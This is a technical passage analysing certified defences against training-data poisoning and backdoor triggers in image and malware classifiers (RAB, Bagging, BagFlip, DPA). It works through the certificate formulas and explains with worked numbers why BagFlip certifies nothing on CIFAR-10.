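The √r comes from treating the training set as one enormous image, made by joining all the training images end to end. The noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, so Cohen and colleagues' result applies to this image as it would to a single photograph, and only the total length of the attacker's change matters. The r copies of the trigger are in different parts of the image, so by Pythagoras their total length is √r·‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the norm of one copy.

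The same factor appears when a detector is given the clean training set and the trigger and must decide whether a noisy training set contains that trigger. With one poisoned image, the noise may hide the trigger completely. With r poisoned images, the detector can subtract the clean versions and average what is left. Averaging keeps the trigger, which is the same in every image, but shrinks the noise by a factor of √r. The worst procedure in the proof behaves like this detector.

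The next table shows the best case, in which all 1,000 models agree, at an error rate of 0.001 for a single test image. The vote ceiling is 0.9931, which corresponds to 2.46 standard deviations. The second column gives the largest trigger norm that RAB can certify at σ = 0.2, and the third gives the noise it would need to certify a trigger of norm 1.

| Poisoned images | Largest trigger norm at σ = 0.2 | Noise σ needed for a trigger of norm 1 |
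|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 500 (1% of CIFAR-10) | 0.022 | 9.1 |
| 5,000 (10% of CIFAR-10) | 0.007 | 29 |

At σ = 0.2, RAB can't certify robustness to a trigger that fully changes one colour value of one pixel, even if only one training image is poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned images, the largest trigger it can certify has a norm of 0.007. If the trigger changes only one colour value of one pixel, that is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The noise in the third column soon becomes too large for pixels that range from 0 to 1, and at σ = 9 little of the photograph would remain.

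Training more models helps only a little. With 100,000 unanimous models instead of 1,000, the number of poisoned images that RAB tolerates at a trigger norm of 0.1 rises from 24 to 58.

The formula doesn't include the size of the training set. For a given trigger, RAB protects against a fixed number of poisoned images, so the certified share shrinks as the dataset grows. Bagging's radius grows with the training set because most bags contain no poisoned image, whereas every RAB model trains on all the poisoned images and has only the noise for protection.

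Gaussian noise is nevertheless a good choice for this purpose. Weber and colleagues also derived a bound for uniform noise, which picks every value in an interval with equal probability. The proof for uniform noise can use only the noisy training sets that both clean and poisoned data could have produced, and each poisoned image multiplies the share of such sets by the same factor. If the trigger changes one value by 0.1 and the uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the Gaussian noise, that factor is 0.86. With unanimous votes, the certificate then covers four poisoned images, compared with 24 for Gaussian noise.

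### What RAB guarantees

Suppose the attacker from the truck example pastes the yellow square onto fifty photographs of trucks, labels all fifty "bird", and later marks a truck with the same square. RAB's certificate guarantees that a model trained on the fifty photographs with the squares gives the marked truck the same label as a model trained on the same photographs without them.

In both training sets, however, the fifty trucks are still labelled "bird". If the wrong labels alone make a model classify this truck as a bird, both models make the same mistake and the certificate remains valid. The square on the test photograph may also cause both models to misclassify it. The proof excludes only the extra effect of putting squares in the training images. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still succeed against RAB, and they leave a defence against both attacks to future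 work.

FeatFlip's guarantee is stronger because it covers labels and compares the attacked prediction with the prediction for a clean test image. Weber and colleagues' general theorem would also allow the comparison with a clean test image. Adding independent noise to the test image would make it one more part of the enormous image, and a trigger of the same norm would change √r to √(r + 1). In the best case at a trigger norm of 0.1, the limit would fall from 24 poisoned training images to 23. The larger drawback is that the models would have to agree on the class of a noisy test image.

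RAB also adds noise to the test image to improve accuracy, since models trained only on noisy images do worse on clean ones. Weber and colleagues generate this noise from a hash of the trained model's file, a short code that the file completely determines. Each model therefore always uses the same noise pattern, so the pattern counts as part of the model and the proof for the training set still holds. Because the pattern is fixed, it gives no protection against changes to the test image.

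### RAB's results on CIFAR-10

In the final version of the paper, Weber and colleagues report that RAB certifies about 24% on CIFAR-10 at a trigger norm of 0.1, with 1,000 models and σ = 0.2. Two features of the experiment make this figure hard to compare with the certified accuracies of Bagging or DPA.

They fine-tuned existing models on 0.1% of the data, which is 50 images for CIFAR-10's training set, so the attacker could poison at most 50. At σ = 0.2, a trigger of this size can be certified only if r is small, because even unanimous votes allow no more than 24 poisoned images. Such a certificate also covers only the images used for fine-tuning and takes the starting model as given.

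They also computed the 24% over only the test images on which the attack had fooled an ordinary model, whereas certified accuracy is normally computed over the whole test set. The images in this subset may well be harder than average, in which case RAB would certify more than 24% of the whole test set.

A trigger with a norm of 0.1 is a weak attack on photographs. An earlier version of the paper reports experiments with two classes at a time, zeros and ones from MNIST and aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, and how often each attack succeeds on undefended models. The table lists the one-pixel attacks from that version. To cover an attack, a certificate would need a radius equal to the combined norm, √r·‖δ‖. The last column gives RAB's certified accuracy at the largest radius in the published results, with σ = 2 on MNIST and σ = 1 on CIFAR-10.

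| Dataset | Trigger norm | Share of images poisoned | Attack success without RAB | Combined norm | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 98.5% at 2.0 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 10% | 99.9% | 36 | 98.2% at 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2% | 11.8% | 1.4 | 73.1% at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 10% | 94.4% | 32 | 62.7% at 0.5 |

Only the radius in the first row is large enough to cover the attack beside it. On MNIST, a trigger of norm 0.1 is dangerous, and RAB can certify against it. On CIFAR-10, the same trigger rarely works even without a defence, and the attack that usually works has a combined norm of 32, more than ten times the limit of 2.46 for 1,000 unanimous models at σ = 1. The certified accuracies of 63% and 73% are valid at a combined norm of 0.5, but they do not cover the attacks in their rows.

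Noise reduced accuracy surprisingly little in these two-class experiments. When Weber and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 1, accuracy on aeroplanes and birds without poisoning fell from 88.1% to 84.9%. At σ = 1, the certificate covers at most six images with a trigger of norm 1. This limit grows with the square of σ, so covering 24 images would take σ = 2.

Weber and colleagues tried two ways to get stronger certificates from the same noise. One was to train the models with differential privacy, which adds further noise to limit the influence of any single example. On MNIST, this cut the success rate of the one-pixel attack with a trigger norm of 1 from 99.9% to 0.4%. But RAB's certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 fell from 98.2% to 54.0% at σ = 2, because the certificate depends on how much the models' predictions agree under noise, and they agreed less.

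The other was to replace the neural networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The defender can calculate its vote shares under Gaussian noise exactly, so there are no models to train and there is no vote ceiling. Certifying one input takes 2.5 seconds with three neighbours, six to seven times faster than with neural networks on CIFAR-10. But Weber and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because comparing raw pixels is too crude for recognising images.

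### Why Zhang and colleagues report zero

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues compared RAB with BagFlip on the same two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and birds. They list RAB's ordinary accuracy as 73.3% and its certified accuracy as 0% at poisoning amounts of 0, 0.1% and 0.2%. For the MNIST digits 0 and 1, they list its certified accuracy as 74.4% at a poisoning amount of 0, and 0% at 1.5% and 3%. They took RAB's results from Weber and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning it, so the 0% figures and the 63% and 73% in the table above describe the same method in different units.

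Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change one feature by any amount, which allows a trigger norm of up to 1, and measure poisoning as a share of the training set. The two classes have 10,000 training images, so 0.1% is ten images, with a combined norm of √10 ≈ 3.2. This exceeds the limit of 2.46 for 1,000 unanimous models at σ = 1, the stronger of the two noise levels in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The zeros at 0.1% and 0.2% therefore follow from the formula, however well the models perform. On MNIST, 1.5% is 190 images with a combined norm of 13.8, which is also far too large to certify.

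The zero at a poisoning amount of 0 needs a different explanation. If the attacker has changed no training image, RAB's guarantee always holds, because the two models it compares are identical. Certified accuracy in RAB's sense would then be the model's accuracy on test images with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' definition also requires the prediction to stay the same when the attacker adds a trigger to a clean test image, which RAB was not designed to prove.

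BagFlip's comparison is also less favourable to RAB than the paper suggests. It treats a one-feature change and a change of norm 1 as the same limit because feature values lie between 0 and 1. Every one-feature change does have a norm of at most 1, but so do many faint patterns spread across all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image. RAB's certificate must also withstand those patterns, including the blending attack that Weber and colleagues tested, which adds a faint fixed noise pattern to the entire image. BagFlip does better than RAB on these two classes, but its attacker may change only one feature per image.

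## BagFlip on MNIST: random bags and random noise combined

The bagging defense that Jia and colleagues certified keeps most corrupted images out of each model's training data but can't hide a trigger in the test image. FeatFlip and RAB hide the trigger under random noise, but each of their models trains on all the corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas in BagFlip by training each model on a small random bag of noisy images and then having it classify a noisy copy of the test image.

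Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in the test image and one pixel in each of 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Training on the whole set includes all 600 changed images, far too many for the noise to mask. A random bag of 100 images contains one of the 600 on average, and more than a third of bags contain none. With bagging, the noise has to mask the changed pixel in the test image and usually no more than two in the bag.

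### The algorithm

Zhang and colleagues first reduce the MNIST digits to pure black and white. BagFlip then works as follows:

1. Draw k training examples at random, with replacement. On MNIST, k is 100.
2. Keep each feature of these examples with probability ρ, the retention probability. Otherwise change it to one of its K other possible values, each of which has probability γ = (1 − ρ)/K. A black-and-white pixel has only one other value, so K = 1.
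3. Add the same kind of noise to the test image. Skip this step when certifying against trigger-less attacks.
4. Train a model on the noisy bag and let it classify the test image.
5. Repeat all this 1,000 times and count the votes.
6. Look up the certified radius in a table prepared in advance, using the vote counts of the winner and the runner-up.

At ρ = 0.8, the noise flips about 157 of the 784 pixels in each digit. At ρ = 1 there is no noise, so BagFlip is the same as Bagging.

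BagFlip can also randomise the training labels, but Zhang and colleagues do not do this in their main MNIST and Contagio experiments. The certificates from those experiments cover changes to pixels or program features but not to labels, so they do not cover an attacker who pastes a mark onto training images and also relabels them.

### Grouping the outcomes

To find the worst procedure that fits the votes, the defender has to sort all outcomes by how much more likely they are with clean data than with poisoned data. On MNIST, there are 60,000¹⁰⁰ ways to draw a bag and 2⁷⁹¹⁸⁴ ways for the noise to flip the pixels of the bag and the test image. Zhang and colleagues make the sorting possible by describing each outcome with two numbers:

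- c is the number of corrupted examples in the bag.
- t compares the noisy data with the clean and the poisoned originals. It is the number of features that differ from the clean version minus the number that differ from the poisoned version.

Pixels the attacker didn't change add equally to both counts and cancel out. In a black-and-white image, each attacked pixel adds −1 to t if it shows its original value after the noise, and +1 if it shows the attacker's value. A high t means the outcome looks poisoned.

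All outcomes with the same t have the same likelihood ratio. Let M be the total number of features in the bag and the test image, and suppose a particular outcome differs from the clean data in Δ features and from the poisoned data in Δ′. The noise produces it from clean data with a probability proportional to γ^Δ · ρ^(M − Δ), and from poisoned data with a probability proportional to γ^Δ′ · ρ^(M − Δ′). Dividing the first by the second gives

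(γ/ρ)^(Δ − Δ′) = (γ/ρ)^t.

The ratio doesn't depend on c, but the probability of each group does, because c determines how many attacked pixels the noise can act on. The value of c follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability r/n of picking a corrupted example on each draw. For a given c, Zhang and colleagues compute the distribution of t by adding one corrupted example at a time, which avoids a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially with k.

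The next table gives probabilities calculated from the formulas for a trigger-less attack on 600 MNIST images (R = 1%), with one changed pixel per image, k = 100 and ρ = 0.8. Each row combines all values of c.

| t | Probability, clean data | Probability, poisoned data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or less | 16.4% | 0.8% | 16 or more |
| −1 | 32.0% | 8.0% | 4 |
| 0 | 42.8% | 42.8% | 1 |
| 1 | 8.0% | 32.0% | 1/4 |
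| 2 or more | 0.8% | 16.4% | 1/16 or less |

The worst procedure returns the winning label on the top rows first. The first two rows contribute only 8.8% on poisoned data, so reaching one half takes another 41.2% from the third row. On clean data this adds up to 16.4 + 32.0 + 41.2 = 89.6%, so a vote share above 0.896 gives a certificate. Because the defender has only a lower bound on the vote share, about 95% of the 1,000 models must agree.

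Bagging alone cannot certify any predictions against this attack, because 63.4% of the bags contain a corrupted image and, without noise, the proof must treat all of their votes as flipped. With noise, a bag that contains a corrupted image often looks exactly like one drawn from clean data, so most of these votes still count.

### Cutting the table from 85 hours to two

The lookup table has an entry for every possible pair of vote counts, or about 250,000 entries for 1,000 models. For each entry, the defender searches for the largest radius that passes the test. Some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so Zhang and colleagues calculate with exact fractions, which is slow. The full calculation for MNIST took 85 hours on one processor core.

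The full calculation covers every c up to 100, although at R = 1% fewer than one bag in ten thousand contains more than six corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the groups with large c and assume the worst case, in which the winning label gets all of their votes on clean data and none on poisoned data. To do this, they subtract the groups' clean probability from p* and apply the usual method to the rest.

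In the four-outcome example from earlier, the vote share was 0.95 and the exact bound on poisoned data was 0.8. Dropping o₄ lowers the vote share to 0.85 and the bound to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. This is still enough for a certificate, but the drop is large because o₄ has a probability of 0.4 on poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the drop in the bound never exceeds the total poisoned-data probability of the dropped groups. In their experiments they keep that total to 0.0001, so the certificates are almost as strong as the exact ones.

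The saving grows with the square of the reduction in c. For a bag of 150 and R = 0.5%, keeping only c ≤ 6 speeds up the main steps about (150/6)² = 625 times. On MNIST, computing the whole table took two hours instead of 85, though Zhang and colleagues later reported eight hours when they compared BagFlip with PECAN. Bagging needs only 16 seconds for its table, but two hours is still short compared with the 16 hours it takes to train the models.

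### Trigger-less attacks on MNIST

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker may change one pixel in each poisoned training image and nothing in the test image.

| Method | R = 0 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, k = 100 | 94.5% | 66.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging, k = 80 | 93.6% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
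| BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | 93.6% | 76.0% | 27.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 | 90.7% | 73.9% | 46.2% | 33.4% | 24.2% | 5.1% |

At R = 1%, BagFlip with ρ = 0.8 certifies 46.2% of the test digits, while Bagging certifies none. Doubling the noise from 10% to 20% of the pixels lowers ordinary accuracy by three points but allows certificates at a much higher R. Up to about R = 0.19%, Bagging certifies more digits than BagFlip with ρ = 0.9 because its models train on images without added noise.

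The second row makes the comparison fairer. Noise and smaller bags both make each model less accurate, though smaller bags also contain fewer corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues therefore shrank Bagging's bags until its ordinary accuracy matched that of BagFlip with ρ = 0.9. BagFlip was still ahead at 0.5%. They didn't search for the best combination of bag size and noise because it would have taken too much computation, so a better-tuned BagFlip might do somewhat better than these figures.

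The result changes when the attacker may rewrite the poisoned images completely:

| Method | R = 0 | 0.13% | 0.27% | 0.40% | 0.53% | 0.83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, k = 100 | 94.5% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 61.5% | 0% |
| Bagging, k = 80 | 93.6% | 89.8% | 84.9% | 78.6% | 68.1% | 0% |
| BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | 93.6% | 89.5% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 56.7% | 0% |
| BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 74.5% | 60.6% | 39.2% | 0% |

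Bagging does better here because its proof doesn't limit how much each image can change. BagFlip's noise can't mask the replacement of an image with a completely different one, so its certificate is hardly better than Bagging's for the same vote counts. Training on noisy images also makes BagFlip's models agree less often.

EMBER, the larger malware dataset, is an exception. At R = 0.20% with unlimited changes, BagFlip with ρ = 0.95 certified 30.4% of the programs, Bagging with the same bag size certified none, and Bagging with slightly smaller bags certified 14.7%. The noise can't have hidden changes to all 2,351 of a program's features. More likely it made the models' predictions agree more often, which happens when noise keeps models from fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

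Bagging also did better than BagFlip on MNIST against an attacker who changes only labels. A label has nine wrong values, and at ρ = 0.9 the noise produces each with probability 1/90, so the attacker's label is 81 times as likely to appear in poisoned data as in clean data. For a black-and-white pixel, the ratio is nine. The random labels also make the models less accurate.

### How the advantage fades with more pixels

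Zhang and colleagues repeated the trigger-less MNIST experiment with ρ = 0.8 for attackers who may change 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels per image. Certified accuracy fell with each increase. The curve for eight pixels nearly coincided with the one for unlimited changes, and Bagging was better from eight pixels up.

Eight pixels are a small part of a digit with 784, but the noise acts on each pixel separately, so together they reveal the change. If the attacker changes one pixel, that pixel has its original value in 80% of noisy copies of the clean image and the attacker's value in 20%. If the attacker changes eight, most of the eight have their original values in 94% of those copies, and most have the attacker's values in only 1%. The worst-case procedure in the proof can therefore almost always tell the clean and altered images apart.

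An approximate formula that Zhang and colleagues derive for trigger-less attacks also shows the effect. With two classes, the prediction holds for every

r < (n / k) · ln(1 / (4p*(1 − p*))) / (2s · (ρ − γ) · ln(ρ/γ)).

The radius is proportional to n/k, as with Bagging, and inversely proportional to s, the number of changed features. For a unanimous vote on MNIST with ρ = 0.8 and s = 1, the formula gives a radius of about 950 images, while the exact method gives about 1,590, so Zhang and colleagues use the exact method or its slightly relaxed version in their experiments.

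### Backdoor attacks on MNIST and Contagio

For backdoor attacks on the full MNIST dataset, Zhang and colleagues used ρ = 0.8 and let the attacker change one pixel in each poisoned training image and one in the test image. BagFlip certified part of the test set, though much less than against trigger-less attacks at the same R. Zhang and colleagues later reported that certified accuracy against these backdoor attacks stays above zero up to R = 1.63%, or about 980 images. Against trigger-less attacks, BagFlip still certified 5.1% of the digits at R = 2.5%.

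The number of models limits how far the curve extends. When all 1,000 models agree, the vote ceiling is 0.9817, and a calculation with the groups c and t gives 1.63% as the largest R that BagFlip can certify. Digits on which even one model disagrees lose their certificate at a smaller R.

On Contagio, Zhang and colleagues trained random forests instead of neural networks, with bags of 30 and ρ = 0.9. BagFlip gave usable backdoor certificates there too. With a unanimous vote, R can reach about 2.2%, or roughly 130 poisoned programs.

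BagFlip did best on the digits 0 and 1, which Zhang and colleagues used for the comparison with Weber and colleagues' RAB. With bags of only 50 images, it achieved these certified accuracies against backdoor attacks:

| Retention probability | Ordinary accuracy | R = 0 | R = 1.5% | R = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.8 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 84.6% |
| ρ = 0.7 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% | 91.9% |

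Three percent is 380 of the 12,665 training images. Zeros and ones look so different that almost every model can classify them correctly after training on 50 noisy examples, even when the noise flips 30% of the pixels. More noise therefore barely lowers the models' accuracy here, and it raises certified accuracy at R = 3% by seven points. As in RAB, the confidence level in this experiment applies to each test image separately, which also raises the vote ceiling.

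For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues first poisoned the training set by modifying 10% of the images with BadNets, a standard method for planting backdoors. A certificate calculated from poisoned data also proves that any clean training set within the radius would have given the same prediction. But a radius of 3% is too small to cover a change to 10% of the images. The certified accuracies therefore measure how much further poisoning the predictions can withstand, but don't prove that the BadNets attack had no effect.

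On the digits 1 and 7, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could change either one pixel or the label of each poisoned image. With ρ = 0.9, BagFlip certified 72% of the digits at R = 0, 46% at 0.5% and 4% at 1%. With ρ = 0.95, it certified 81%, 60% and 0%. The lower noise at ρ = 0.95 gives better results at small R because fewer training labels are wrong, but certified accuracy falls to zero at a smaller R.

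### The size of the trigger

All the backdoor results on full MNIST concern a trigger of one black-and-white pixel. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses a different pixel in every image, but a 3 × 3 square is too large to certify. At ρ = 0.8, even a three-pixel trigger would require a vote share of 0.992 with completely clean training data, which exceeds the ceiling of 0.9817 for the full test set. A two-pixel trigger requires 0.969, which leaves some room for poisoning.

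Larger changes to each image weaken the guarantee more in a backdoor attack than in a trigger-less one, because the trigger is in the test image in every run, whereas many bags contain no changed training image. Those bags contribute to the guarantee even when the attacker completely rewrites training images.

### What a one-pixel trigger costs

With the same retention probability and bag size, the trigger raises the vote share needed to certify an MNIST prediction at R = 1% from 0.896 to 0.956. The models also have to classify a noisy test image, which makes them disagree more often. Fewer predictions can therefore be certified at every R, and the curve ends at a smaller R.

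The table gives the largest number of poisoned examples that BagFlip can certify if all 1,000 models agree. The figures are for one changed feature and use the vote ceiling for each full test set.

| Dataset | n/k | Without a trigger | With a trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ρ = 0.8 | 600 | about 1,590 | about 980 | about 610 |
| Contagio, ρ = 0.9 | 200 | about 320 | about 130 | about 190 |

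On both datasets, the trigger reduces the certified radius by about n/k training examples, because a changed test image affects the proof much like one extra corrupted example in every bag, and it takes n/k corrupted training examples to put one into the average bag. With small bags and plenty of data, BagFlip can still certify some radius after this reduction.

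## BagFlip on CIFAR-10: no certificate even with clean training data

On MNIST and Contagio, a one-feature trigger reduces BagFlip's certified radius by about n/k training examples. If the same holds on CIFAR-10, the reduction would be about 50 images with bags of 1,000. The radius without a trigger is only about 38 images at ρ = 0.9, even when all 1,000 models agree, so no certified radius would remain.

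In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip's certified accuracy against backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 is "zero even at R = 0", where the training data is clean, and they omit the plot for that reason. They used bags of 1,000 images and assumed an attacker who may change one feature per image.

At R = 0 the training data is clean and the attacker can change only one colour value of one pixel in the test photograph. BagFlip still can't prove that its prediction stays correct for any of the 10,000 test photographs. In PECAN's terms, these predictions have no certificate, which is different from having a radius of 0.

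### What one changed colour value demands

Without a trigger, a two-class prediction at R = 0 needs only a vote share above 0.5.

BagFlip's worst-case argument also gives the required vote share with a trigger. Because the training data are clean, the random bags and their noise have the same probabilities with and without the attack, which changes only the attacked colour value of the test image. With four levels per colour value on CIFAR-10, K = 3 and γ = (1 − ρ)/3. The table uses ρ = 0.9.

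| Level shown after the noise | Probability, original test image | Probability, test image with trigger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original level | 0.9 | 0.0333 | 27 |
| Either of the two remaining levels | 0.0667 | 0.0667 | 1 |
| The attacker's level | 0.0333 | 0.9 | 1/27 |

The worst procedure returns the winning label on the first two rows. They make up 0.9667 of the probability for the original image but only 0.1 for the image with the trigger. To reach one half, the winning label needs another 0.4 from the last row, which corresponds to 0.4/27 = 0.0148 for the original image. The required vote share is therefore 0.9667 + 0.0148 = 0.9815.

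There is a quicker way to get the general formula. A share 1 − p* of the votes goes against the winning label. In the worst case, all of these votes come from runs in which the noise happened to produce the attacker's level. The trigger makes such runs ρ/γ times as likely, so the votes against the winner grow to (1 − p*)·ρ/γ. The prediction is safe if this is less than one half:

p* > 1 − γ/(2ρ).

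The proof needs so much agreement because the vote count alone can't rule out networks that depend on a single colour value, though no sensible network works this way. Suppose every model votes "truck" unless the attacked colour value equals the level the attacker chose. On the original photograph at ρ = 0.9, that level appears by chance in 3.3% of the noisy copies, so "truck" gets 96.7% of the votes. After the attacker sets the colour value to that level, "truck" gets 10%.

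### The requirement meets the vote ceiling

With 1,000 models, the highest provable vote share across the whole test set is 0.9817. The next table compares this ceiling with the formula. All its figures are calculations, not published results. The fourth column assumes that all dissenting votes go to one rival class. If they are split among several classes, somewhat fewer models have to agree. The last column gives the number of poisoned training images, each with one changed feature, that the certificate covers if the vote is unanimous.

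| Dataset | ρ | Vote share required at R = 0 | Models out of 1,000 that must agree | Radius if all 1,000 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two levels | 0.8 | 0.875 | about 930 | about 980 images |
| MNIST, two levels | 0.9 | 0.944 | about 981 | about 370 images |
| CIFAR-10, four levels | 0.7 | 0.929 | about 970 | about 60 images |
| CIFAR-10, four levels | 0.8 | 0.958 | about 990 | about 29 images |
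| CIFAR-10, four levels | 0.9 | 0.9815 | 1,000 | 0 images |
| CIFAR-10, four levels | 0.95 | 0.9912 | not possible | no certificate |

At ρ = 0.9, the ceiling exceeds the requirement by less than 0.0003, so a single dissenting model voids the certificate, even if it votes for a class that no other model chose. Even a unanimous vote certifies the prediction only against the trigger. If the attacker may also change one colour value in one of the 50,000 training images, the worst-case share of votes against the winner rises from 0.493 to 0.508, and the proof fails.

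At ρ = 0.95, the proof fails regardless of what the models predict. Even if all 1,000 models labeled every noisy photograph correctly, the certified accuracy would still be zero.

Zhang and colleagues do not state which ρ they used for the backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10. Their trigger-less experiments on that dataset used 0.9 and 0.95. In the PECAN paper, they write that BagFlip can flip 20% of the pixels on MNIST, but that they had to reduce this to 5% on CIFAR-10 and EMBER to maintain ordinary accuracy. This suggests ρ = 0.95, in which case the reported result would be zero however the models voted. If they used ρ = 0.9 instead, the zero means that no photograph received all 1,000 votes for its correct class.

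The PECAN paper also describes a second attempt, in which Zhang and colleagues reran BagFlip on CIFAR-10 with bags of 2,000 images and fully connected networks instead of the original ResNets, a standard type of image-recognition network. They made the change so that BagFlip and PECAN would use the same kind of model. BagFlip performed as poorly as it had with the original bag size and networks. This is probably because bag size and network type don't appear in the formula, so they can help only by making the models agree more often, which makes no difference at ρ = 0.95 with 1,000 models.

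### More models would not be enough

Training more models raises the ceiling. The number of unanimous models needed for a certificate at R = 0 is approximately

N ≈ (2ρ/γ) · ln(1/α),

where α is the error rate for a single estimate. With α = 10⁻⁸, as for the full CIFAR-10 test set, the exact number is 986 at ρ = 0.9 and 2,091 at ρ = 0.95.

A defender certifying only one photograph, who wouldn't have to divide the error rate among 10,000, would still fail at ρ = 0.95. With the error rate of 0.001 divided among the ten classes, 1,000 unanimous models give a lower bound of 0.9908 on the vote share. The requirement is 0.9912, which would take 1,046 unanimous models.

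Training 2,091 models would take a little over two days on one graphics processor at the speed Levine and Feizi report for models trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so computing time isn't a serious obstacle to doubling the ensemble. Getting all the models to agree is harder. With 10,000 models at ρ = 0.95, about 9,960 would have to choose the same class. Even with an unlimited number of models, more than 99.1% would have to agree.

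### Why the models rarely agree

Accuracy figures from partitioning suggest how far CIFAR-10 models are from such agreement. Levine and Feizi's networks, each trained on 1,000 clean photographs, were right only 56% of the time. A majority vote corrects many of these errors, but BagFlip's backdoor proof treats every dissenting vote as a possible response to the trigger, so the errors count against the prediction even when the majority is right.

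Large majorities were rare among DPA's models, even though neither the training images nor the test images contained noise. With 50 partitions, DPA certified 19.4% of the test photographs against 20 insertions or deletions. This certificate requires the correct class to lead by at least 40 votes, so at least 40 of the 50 models must agree. BagFlip at ρ = 0.9 requires the equivalent of all 50 models agreeing.

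BagFlip trains its models on degraded images. It reduces each colour value to one of four levels, and at ρ = 0.95 its noise changes about 154 of the 3,072 values in each image. A changed value moves to any of the other three levels with equal probability, so a very dark red can become the brightest one. BagFlip degrades the test photograph in the same way, with new noise for each model. Two models can therefore give different predictions because they were trained on different samples of images, the noise changed those images differently, or they classified different noisy copies of the test photograph.

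Zhang and colleagues attribute BagFlip's failure to this low tolerance for noise. MNIST digits probably tolerate more noise because they are a few thick strokes on an empty background, where a flipped pixel is easy to recognise as a stray dot. In a small photograph, colour and texture help to distinguish a truck from a car or a bird from an aeroplane, and random colour values obscure both.

The proof requires a lot of noise, because the attacker's level must appear often enough by chance that finding it in the test image is weak evidence of an attack. But that much noise hurts accuracy, because the models have only 1,000 photographs from which to learn ten classes. Some values of ρ meet both requirements on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, reducing the noise to protect accuracy raises the required vote share above the ceiling.

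The defender could instead make the bags larger, which does not weaken the proof at R = 0 because the training data are clean. But if the attacker can also poison training images, the radius shrinks in inverse proportion to the bag size k. At ρ = 0.8, a unanimous vote certifies against about 29 poisoned images with bags of 1,000, but only two or three with bags of 10,000.

### More noise on aeroplanes and birds

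An experiment on two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and birds, partially tests the formula. Zhang and colleagues ran BagFlip on these classes at two noise levels to compare it with Weber and colleagues' RAB. The table shows their results for an attacker who changes one feature per image, with the calculated requirement added.

| ρ | Vote share required at R = 0 | Ordinary accuracy | R = 0 | R = 0.1% | R = 0.2% |
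|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.958 | 73.1% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.929 | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 29.2% |

Raising the noise from 20% to 30% of the colour values lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and raised certified accuracy at R = 0 by 24.2 points. The formula predicts this if the models' votes stay roughly the same. About 978 of the 1,000 models have to agree on a photograph at ρ = 0.8, but only about 955 at ρ = 0.7. The number that can disagree doubles from about 22 to about 45, and many photographs evidently fall between these two limits.

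The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lower requirement, because the extra noise also changes the models' votes. On EMBER, noise seems to have made models agree more often in one of the trigger-less experiments, and it could have done the same here.

Most of BagFlip's loss comes from allowing the attacker to change the test image. At ρ = 0.8, allowing a trigger of one colour value lowers BagFlip from 73.1% to 16.8%, a loss of 56 points. Also allowing the attacker to poison 20 of the 10,000 training images lowers it by another ten points. At ρ = 0.7, the losses are 31 and 12 points.

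Bag size doesn't explain why BagFlip certifies some of these photographs and none on the full dataset. The bags contain 200 images, so the training set again holds 50 bags. Three other conditions are easier:

- The models only have to choose between two classes, and aeroplanes and birds still look different under noise that would probably ruin a ten-class model.
- Because of this, the defender can use ρ = 0.8 or 0.7, where the requirement is well below the ceiling.
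- The confidence level applies to each test image separately. If Zhang and colleagues had divided the error rate among all 2,000 test images, about 987 models instead of 978 would have had to agree at ρ = 0.8, and certified accuracy would have been lower than 16.8%.

The two-class results suggest that the zero result on the full dataset depends partly on how much accuracy the defender will give up. At ρ = 0.7, a ten-class ensemble could certify any photograph on which about 970 of its 1,000 models agreed, and a few easy photographs might reach that level. But ordinary accuracy would be lower than at ρ = 0.95, and Zhang and colleagues chose the noise level to preserve it.

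### Finer colours

The number of levels per colour value matters as much as the amount of noise. When the noise changes a value, every other level is equally likely. With more levels, the noise produces the attacker's chosen level less often, so that level is easier to distinguish from noise when it appears. The table shows the effect at ρ = 0.9 for one changed value, using the error rate for the full CIFAR-10 test set.

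| Levels per colour value | Chance that noise produces the attacker's level | Vote share required at R = 0 | Unanimous models required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 0.9444 | 323 |
| 4 | 1 in 30 | 0.9815 | 986 |
| 16 | 1 in 150 | 0.9963 | about 5,000 |
| 256 | 1 in 2,550 | 0.9998 | about 84,500 |

Each colour value in an ordinary image file has 256 possible levels. With this kind of noise, BagFlip could not certify such images with any realistic number of models, so the defender has to coarsen them to fewer levels. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the defender coarsens every image, and an attacker who changes one original colour value, by any amount, changes at most one coarse value.

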